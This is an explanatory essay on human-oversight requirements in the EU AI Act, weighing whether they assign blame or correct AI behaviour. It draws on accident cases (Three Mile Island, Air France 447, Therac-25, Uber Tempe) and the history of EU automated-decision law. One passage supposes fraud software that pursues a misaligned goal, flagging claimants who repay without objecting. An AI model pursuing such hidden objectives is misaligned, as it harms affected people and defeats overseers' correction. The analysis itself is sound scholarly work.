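# Human oversight requirements: assigning responsibility or correcting AI behaviour?

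## What do human oversight rules require, and what might they be for?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people who can understand, override or stop an AI system supervise it while it is in use. Many laws now require this for some systems. The best-known requirement is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which carry the Act's strictest product duties and include many systems for hiring, credit or public benefits.

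Human oversight rules can be read in two ways. The allocation reading holds that they mainly determine who is answerable when a system causes harm, while the correction reading holds that they exist so that people can detect and correct what a system does. If a supervisor has little power over the system, the rule still works under the allocation reading, because someone is answerable, but it fails under the correction reading.

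### A benefits agency and its fraud flags

In an invented example, a benefits agency buys software that searches payment records for signs of fraud. Every week the software flags 1,000 claimants. It is right about 900 of them, but the other 100 have done nothing dishonest. Caseworkers review the flags, and the agency stops a claimant's payments only after a caseworker confirms the flag.

If the caseworkers confirm every flag, 100 innocent people a week lose their payments. Overriding the software more often does not help much by itself. Caseworkers who dismissed every second flag unread would spare about 50 innocent claimants but also let about 450 frauds go. To correct the system, they have to tell innocent claimants from fraudulent ones.

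The company that made the software is the provider, which in the AI Act means whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The agency is the deployer, which means a person or organisation that uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A caseworker the agency assigns to supervise the software is an overseer.

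The caseworkers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Nine flags in ten are correct, so some trust is reasonable, but the habit of confirming them carries over to the one that is wrong. Experts are also prone to it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

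Suppose a caseworker confirms a wrong flag and the claimant, left without income, loses her flat. Accountability means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it. One form is legal liability, where a court might order the agency or the provider to pay damages. Outside court, a parliamentary committee might question the agency's director, or the agency might discipline the caseworker.

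The software might also have a misaligned goal, meaning that it pursues an objective different from what its developers, its users or the people affected want. If the provider trained it on past cases in which the agency got money back, it might have learned to pick out claimants who repay without objecting, whether or not they cheated. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment in much this way for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It says an agent may have acquired dispositions that diverge from the agenda its user set. A caseworker could dismiss all 100 wrong flags in a week and never learn of such a goal, because it could also have produced many of the 900 right ones.

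*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS, rather than caseworkers, to flag people for fraud. The software sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody was checking. The agency charged those who did not reply and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong. The two figures describe different sets of cases, so the gap between them does not measure how many errors the reviewers caught, and a 44 per cent error rate after review is weak evidence that review works. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

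### What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For the benefits agency, this rules out a screen that shows only a name and a red light.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so it is partly a backstop to those requirements. The paragraph does not mention blame, liability or compensation.

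Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the product, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the fraud software might display the records behind each flag, which is a built-in measure, and come with an instruction that no caseworker should review more than a certain number of flags a day, which the agency would carry out. The provider may use either type or both. Whichever it chooses, it must work out the measures before the system goes on the market or into service.

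Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. This duty is again the provider's, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all of it. The five abilities are:

- (a) to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. A caseworker would know, for instance, that the software often misreads irregular income.
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias. The text asks for awareness and sets no standard for how well overseers must resist the bias.
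- (c) to interpret the output correctly. Does a score of 80 mean an 80 per cent chance of fraud, or only a higher score than 80 per cent of claimants?
- (d) to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Dismissing a flag is the everyday case.
- (e) to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

How far a provider can meet this list depends on the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that paragraph 4 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents in practice. The fraud software is an easier case because it produces a list once a week and then takes no further action.

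Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The benefits agency's fraud software does not identify people by face, so paragraph 5 does not apply to the agency.

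Article 26(2), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This complements the provider's duty to supply a button that dismisses a flag. The agency has to assign someone who knows when to press it and whose manager will let the decision stand.

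Article 26(3) leaves the agency, as deployer, free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures, including how many such people it assigns, and neither article sets a minimum time per decision. Two caseworkers sharing 1,000 flags over a 40-hour week would have just under five minutes for each, while twenty would have 48 minutes. Article 26(5) also requires the agency itself to tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products), and to suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the software as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines.

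None of these provisions puts a duty on the overseer. The provider must enable the caseworker to oversee the system, and the agency must appoint and support her, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) sets out consequences for her if she confirms a wrong flag. Other law, such as employment law, may do so.

Commentary on the Act does not always keep this clear, partly because "responsible" can mean having a job to do or having to answer for the result. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes who is responsible for human oversight in a list of compliance questions, and suggests the developer or the recruiter. Here, being responsible means having the job. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on technical checks for compliance, goes further by describing Article 14 as requiring that "ultimate responsibility remains with human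 operators". This is the allocation reading, although Article 14 does not contain the word "responsibility".

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply to anyone. They were to bind stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date an amending regulation took effect, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2) alone and postponed their application to two new dates:

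- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which is where the stand-alone systems fall.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The original Act also set a later deadline, which the amending regulation kept, for systems intended for public authorities that are on the market or in service before the new rules begin to apply. Their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The benefits agency can use this deadline if its software is in service before 2 December 2027 and the provider makes no significant change to the design. A private company whose system met the same conditions would have no deadline.

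According to the regulation's preamble, the delay happened because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up their governance and assessment arrangements. The delay means there is no record of enforcement, so anyone who wants to know what Article 14 does in practice has to reason from older rules, accidents with other automated systems, and experiments.

### Acting before a decision, or watching over it

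Instead of waiting for a caseworker to confirm each flag, the benefits agency could let the software stop payments automatically every Friday unless a caseworker had vetoed the flag by then. The same people would see the same flags on the same screen. Baum and Laux (2026) hold in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these two arrangements differ in kind.

In the agency's actual procedure, the caseworker's role is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no effective decision without her. Baum and Laux call this a gate, or a "human in the loop". In the Friday version, her role is corrective. The process finishes by default, but she can prevent, change or override the result. They call this a switch, or a "human on the loop". The distinction depends on what happens if the person does nothing, so a compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine.

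Baum and Laux then reserve the term "human oversight" for a demanding version of the switch. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A caseworker who must click "approve" 1,000 times and does so by rote is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. One person can be both in the loop and an overseer, as the agency's caseworkers are meant to be, but Baum and Laux warn that this invites automation bias and conflicts of interest, because she is checking a process she also runs. Where one person has to fill both roles because nobody else is available, they suggest adding a second, independent reviewer at another level of the organisation.

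Corrective involvement can also happen before or after a decision. A supervisor might review the logs every month and have the provider adjust the software. Or the agency might set limits in advance, such as barring the software from flagging anyone over a trivial overpayment, and revise them as results come in. Baum and colleagues argue that AI agents need human involvement in advance, because approving every step would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, while a review of the overall pattern may come after the harm is done.

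The taxonomy is a proposal, not an interpretation of the Act's terms. It fits most of Article 14 well, since overriding, reversing and stopping all act on a process that would otherwise continue. Paragraph 5 fits less well because it forbids action until two people have confirmed the match, which makes it a gate, although the article is about oversight.

A gate, which requires sign-off, puts a caseworker's name on all 1,000 decisions, whether or not anyone opened the file. A switch, which only allows someone to intervene, may leave no name on a decision unless somebody did. A gate can therefore make someone answerable for every decision without correcting any of them.

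### Nine reasons for wanting a person there

Crootof and colleagues identified nine roles that a regulator might want a human in the loop to play. They use "human in the loop" more broadly than Baum and Laux, to mean any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision.

| Role | What the caseworker would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Dismiss wrong flags, allow for circumstances the software cannot see, offset a bias against some group |
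| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it malfunctions |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Spare the claimant being judged by a machine alone |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, in law or otherwise |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human being |
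| Interface | Pass information between the claimant and the software |

The roles overlap and the list is open-ended. What Crootof and colleagues object to is silence about the choice: policymakers who put a person in the loop "rarely articulate what role they want that human to play". This is a judgement from wide reading in law, with no count behind it, but the consequence they draw is easy to check against the benefits agency. A caseworker who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. If her task is to give reasons, she needs insight into how the software reached its result and no power to alter it. And if she is there as a liability sponge, a person who absorbs legal or moral liability without real power over the outcome, her mere presence may be enough. (A near relation is the "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for an operator who takes the blame for a system's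 failure despite having had limited control over it.)

However, accountability can be genuine. Crootof and colleagues accept that an operator with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision might legitimately be responsible for it. A caseworker with 48 minutes per file and a manager who backs her meets or nearly meets these conditions, but one with five minutes may not.

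They also tried to infer from the 2021 draft of the AI Act which roles it intended for human oversight. The draft's stated aim for oversight, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, is also in the adopted text. They read the protection of health and safety as largely corrective, and the reference to fundamental rights as including dignity. They did not find accountability among the goals.

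### The two readings as testable claims

The correction reading covers the first two roles in the table, and the allocation reading covers the fifth. Six roles fit neither reading, so evidence against one reading is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a rule might be mostly about dignity or mostly for show.

On the allocation reading, the benefits agency's oversight rule changes who has to explain, pay or face discipline when a wrong flag gets through. That could be true even if the caseworkers catch none of the 100. It would be false if courts, employers and regulators held the same people responsible, with the same consequences, whether or not the rule existed.

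According to the correction reading, when overseers have the abilities in Article 14(4) and the authority in Article 26(2), markedly fewer than 100 wrong flags a week lead to stopped payments, while most of the 900 right ones still do. This reading would be doubtful if trained and authorised overseers let through about as many wrong flags as the software would have produced alone.

Both claims can be true of the same rule, or both false. As stated here, they concern only a rule's effects, but people who hold either reading are usually making a claim about its purpose too. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from not distinguishing between a rule's stated purpose, its legal structure and its effect in practice.

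The stated purpose is the one the legislator declared, which for Article 14 appears in paragraph 2, though the drafting records may add to it or complicate it. Legal structure means who owes which duty to whom, and what follows from a breach. The structure of Articles 14 and 26(2) offers some support for both purposes, correcting AI behaviour and assigning responsibility. The articles require a power to override and stop the system, which a liability sponge would not need. They also assign every task to a provider or a deployer, and a breach may later help decide who pays. But any enforceable duty has to belong to somebody, so a rule that makes the agency responsible for appointing competent caseworkers is not necessarily meant to provide someone to blame for the wrong flags.

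A rule's effect is also separate from its purpose. Suppose the caseworkers catch five of the 100 wrong flags and the agency dismisses one caseworker over a case that got through. The rule has then allocated blame and corrected very little, even if every legislator who voted for it wanted only to protect claimants. One therefore can't infer the legislators' intent from the rule's effect, or its effect from a sincere preamble.

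Effect is also the hardest to observe from outside. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can see only whether the deployer followed procedure by appointing and training someone. An inspector at the benefits agency could find complete appointment and training records whether the caseworkers were catching 90 of the 100 wrong flags or none.

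## When does an operator take the blame for a system they barely control?

After a serious accident, reporters, investigators and prosecutors have to say who failed, and in several well-documented cases they blamed the operator first. This can happen without anyone planning it. Operators are most likely to be blamed when they made a real and obvious mistake and the machinery can still count as having worked as designed. A rule or job description that makes them the last safeguard increases the risk.

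Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure despite having limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish also uses the term "liability sponge", which is broader because it applies no matter who benefits from the blame. A benefits caseworker who takes the blame for a wrong fraud flag is a liability sponge, and she is also a moral crumple zone if blaming her makes the software look faultless.

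### Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In its reactors, water in one circuit carries heat away from the core, and water in another takes up that heat and turns to steam. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second reactor's steam circuit.

At first the automation worked as designed, shutting down the reactor and starting backup pumps. Then a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. According to Elish, no indicator in the control room showed this.

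The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms sounding, they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended better design of the controls, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish counters that the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and had told workers to take shortcuts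 when testing valves.

The commission's sentence is probably true, which makes this kind of blame hard to argue with. The core would probably have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone, but it would probably also have survived if the relief valve had closed or if a gauge had shown the real water level, so it is a choice to call the operators' action the cause and the other failures the circumstances.

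### Air France 447, 2009

Thirty years later, an Airbus A330 flying from Brazil to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330's controls send the pilots' commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In its usual mode, Normal Law, the computer blocks any command that would stall the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up. When part of the system fails, the computer switches to Alternate Law, which doesn't have this protection.

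Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that measurement, so the aircraft went into Alternate Law and an alarm sounded. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. The remedy is to push the nose down, but the pilot kept pulling. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and the aircraft would stall at 10. After 77 seconds the angle was 23 degrees, but the aircraft was still high enough to recover.

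The cockpit's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control stick, so neither knew that one was pushing while the other pulled. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

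French investigators found a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets led with the pilots, who had lost what the investigators called "cognitive control". CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

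### Why a certified autopilot rarely counts as the part that failed

Certification is a large part of Elish's explanation. Regulators certify an autopilot as a closed system that does not have to handle every condition. Under the US guidance she cites, the autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.

Suppose an autopilot encounters conditions outside its limits and hands control to the pilot with the required notice. The pilot then misreads a confusing set of alarms and crashes. The failure lies in the interaction between pilot and machine, but no certificate covers that interaction. Because the autopilot met its standard, the blame falls on the pilot.

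US law points the same way. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. On paper the pilot is no liability sponge, because responsibility and authority come together. Elish's objection is that automation has taken over much of the practical control while the responsibility has stayed where it was. (She does not oppose automation, which she credits with making flying much safer.)

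These texts illustrate a way of thinking, but they did not apply to Flight 447, a French airliner flying over the Atlantic. The certification guidance she cites is for a US category of small aircraft.

Article 14 of the AI Act differs from this model in one respect, in that it extends the provider's design duty to the interface. A provider whose alarms misled the overseer could not use the defence available to an autopilot's maker, that the software handed over control on time.

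### The Therac-25, where the manufacturer took the blame

Not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error message saying it had not. The technician would then repeat the dose. The manufacturer faced many lawsuits, and a *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal radiation dose to a "Computer Mistake".

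Elish concludes from the contrast that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, when news coverage appears before any inquiry has reported. The Therac-25 overdoses became public almost two years after they began, and by then months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault.

The operator's position also matters. The Therac-25 technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. The Three Mile Island operators knew of a malfunction but lacked the information or authority to correct it, and the Air France pilots had enough information but were badly placed to act on it. The Therac-25 also plainly failed to do what its makers intended, whereas she describes the other two systems as performing as designed. Her description fits the automation, but not the valve that jammed at Three Mile Island or the sensors that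 froze on the Air France plane.

One cannot tell from a single counterexample which of these differences kept the blame off the technicians. The most likely one seems to be that they could not have known about the problem, since it is hard to accuse someone of missing something nobody could see.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

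| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicts her path correctly | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
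| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Steers left, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact, and Uber relied on the safety driver instead.

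The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These figures come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors, but independent track tests also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed sharply.

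Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that she was looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

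Uber had made her job harder. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails.

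The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's actions and decisions. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

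Prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county, Yavapai. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and gave no reasons. The case against the driver went back to the local office. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

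In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

### Did the safety driver take blame that belonged to Uber?

Elish wrote before the final report and thought a moral crumple zone might be forming in the Tempe case. She noted that within days of the crash the local police chief had said Uber would "likely not be at fault" and had not ruled out charges against the driver. She also questioned whether it was reasonable to give anyone the driver's job, given how badly people take over from automation at short notice.

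Vasquez's case only partly meets the condition of limited control. She had a clear view of the road, and a steering wheel and brake pedal that overrode the software immediately, which is far more than the operators at Three Mile Island had. But she had no say in the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the missing colleague. Through these choices, Uber had decided how much would depend on her control of the car in the last few seconds.

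The driver deserved some of the blame. She broke a phone rule that she knew, and either an attentive driver or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have saved Herzberg. The inquiry strengthened the case against both the driver and the company. The widely shown video made the road look very dark, but when police repeated the drive at night, an officer in the car saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

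Tempe is a weaker example than Three Mile Island of an operator taking the blame for a system they barely control. Only the driver was convicted, and even if she was at fault, blaming her could have shielded Uber, so Uber's managers may have received too little blame. But prosecutors can decline to charge a company for many reasons, such as the difficulty of proving that an organisation committed a crime, and Polk did not give the reason in the letter. The safety board also faulted Uber, and the settlement shows that civil liability can fall differently from criminal guilt.

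It also gives little support to the idea that Uber put a person in the car to absorb liability. Suppressing the brakes for a second makes sense only if someone is expected to be watching the road. The driver was there to correct the software, and Uber did far too little to make that workable.

### How people divide blame between a driver and a machine

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used invented crashes to test how blame changes when the human is removed, which case studies cannot do. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. A main driver steered the car, and a second driver was supposed to step in if the main driver erred. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. For machines, they also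 averaged the ratings of the car and of the company that made it.

In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had erred, and they blamed humans and machines about equally. In the other version, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, roughly as happened in Tempe. Both drivers had erred, and participants blamed the machine less. A human main driver received about 17 points more blame than a machine main driver in the first study, which had 786 participants, and about 13 points more in the second, which had 382 participants in the shared-control conditions.

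The machine and its maker received 11 to 16 points less blame for the same behaviour when a person in the car also made a mistake. A machine that drove at the pedestrian scored 68 for blame when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human. In the second study, a fully autonomous car scored 76, while a machine with a human backup scored 60. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less competent does not explain the gap.

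This is good evidence for part of Elish's claim, but it cannot show that people blame operators who had no real chance to act, because the human in these stories could have prevented the death and did not. The effect also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Participants read only short descriptions, so a jury that had spent days hearing about disabled brakes might judge differently. Awad and colleagues worry, however, that juries would share the bias and so put too little pressure on manufacturers.

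### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Answering for a system can be a burdensome part of everyday work, even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management or in jobs that scheduling software organised.

The clinicians used AI as an assistant and kept the final decision. In finance, software approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customers. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record". "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer could not explain why one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not. Two branch managers had seen refusals that seemed to ignore the reason for a past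 bankruptcy, such as a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and the software gave them little opportunity to record that reason.

The study's term for this is "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes although authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI system. But these bankers are not overseers in the AI Act's sense, because they could not override the refusals. They also faced only half of accountability, since they had to give explanations but do not describe courts or employers punishing them for the software's errors.

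The third group is closer to the benefits agency's caseworkers. Its members could depart from the software's output, but doing so was harder than accepting it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Someone in that position can technically correct the system, but has to justify every correction and hardly ever has to explain agreeing.

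A sample of sixteen people cannot show how common these difficulties are. The people in each role also came almost entirely from one line of work, so the bankers' difficulties may have as much to do with banking as with AI. Other research from 2026 has similar findings. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Özdemir and colleagues, who found that frontline supervisors took on accountability for algorithmic decisions they could neither fully understand nor contest. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić drew on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology for an article in *Harvard Business Review*. According to the summary in SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), firms expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. When those workers could not keep learning from the people they were explaining to, the duty to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept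 the AI's answer.

### Blame without a plan

Elish studies cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She expects those perceptions to influence formal decisions through news coverage and accident reports, and she suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Both ideas are plausible, but her cases do not test them. She also chose the cases to illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how often operators, rather than manufacturers, take the blame.

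She also allows that an operator may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". Hurried news coverage and a certificate that covers only the software can produce a moral crumple zone even if nobody wants one. Evidence that legislators wanted a scapegoat therefore has to come from what they wrote and argued while drafting the oversight rule, not from the fact that an operator was blamed.

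## What did the drafters of EU law say oversight was for?

The drafters of the AI Act said human oversight was meant to prevent or reduce harm, and they dealt with liability in separate documents. Their stated purpose therefore better supports the view that oversight is for correcting AI behaviour. The evidence from the older EU rules on automated decisions is more mixed, because their drafters also feared that officials would defer to a computer and stop taking responsibility for their own decisions. That fear goes back to France in the 1970s.

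### A French worry about infallible computers

The French government appointed a commission on computers and civil liberties in 1974, after the press and public reacted strongly to plans such as SAFARI, which would have used a single identity number across all public files. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few abuses, but it was uneasy about the computer's reputation for never being wrong. It wrote that a computer cannot be surprised by faulty data or reasoning, but that its results still carry authority, which the people who use it generally have an interest in invoking.

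That last remark is about blame as well as error. If the benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, its staff may find it convenient to say that the computer flagged the claimant. The commission would let computers prepare decisions, provided a person really exercised judgement before making them. In its view, leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a machine would be a *démission*, an abdication.

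The commission also described how an official could unintentionally lose power over a decision. For example, specialists build a model of a city's transport system that gives quick answers in impressive numerical detail. The official responsible for the decision usually can't analyse the model and has only common sense to set against it, so in practice the specialists play a major part in the decision. The commission wanted to warn officials never to rely on a model's conclusions alone, and to oblige specialists to disclose their data and reasoning.

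The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text the French parliament adopted, and it became law in January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed someone's conduct on an automated profile. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Neither article specified who would answer for a wrong decision.

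### "Abdicating his own responsibilities"

In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) traces Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive to this French law. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions had legal or other significant effects on them and relied on an evaluation of personal traits such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

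The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting it. One, given in 1990, was to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about them. If a powerful institution decided on the basis of someone's "data shadow" alone, that person could not influence the result. This reason concerns the person's own say in the decision, so it doesn't support reading oversight either as a way to assign responsibility or as a way to correct AI behaviour.

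In 1992 the Commission revised its proposal and added a reason much closer to the French one. It wrote that a computer's result seems objective and beyond dispute, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

This sentence can support both readings. Attaching too much weight to a machine's output is automation bias, which is a concern of the correction reading. Abdicated responsibility sounds more like the allocation reading, but Bygrave takes the responsibilities in question to be investigating and deciding, not accepting blame if things go wrong. The two kinds of responsibility are connected, because an official who has not really decided anything cannot give honest reasons for the decision or fairly take the blame for it. The judgement that would make him answerable might also let him catch a mistake.

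The Commission worried that officials would avoid responsibility by blaming the machine, while Elish worried that the machine's makers would avoid it by blaming an operator. Requiring a human decision-maker deals with the first problem, but it can create the second if that person has no real say in the decision.

The Commission gave the example of an employer who rejects an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. Under the 1992 text, the amount of human judgement had to match the danger to the individual. A bank could approve loans automatically, but it had to protect an applicant with a bad score, perhaps by delaying its answer until a person had studied the case. The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused because a job-seeker, for example, does not deal with an employer on equal terms.

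Bygrave argued that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if somebody formally makes it but nobody actively assesses the computer's result. This is a test of real influence, and a liability sponge would fail it. The remedy was weak, however, because on Bygrave's reading a successful objection obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically but not to change them. The right also depended on so many conditions that Bygrave compared it to a house of cards.

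### From the GDPR to SCHUFA

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the rule as Article 22. Bygrave's *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* counts it among the provisions meant to bring automated decisions under greater human control. Article 22 permits a solely automated decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The Commission had rejected consent as a ground in 1992. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

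In 2014, Parliament proposed covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and requiring a human assessment with an explanation. The final article kept only "solely", so an organisation might hope to escape the rule by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

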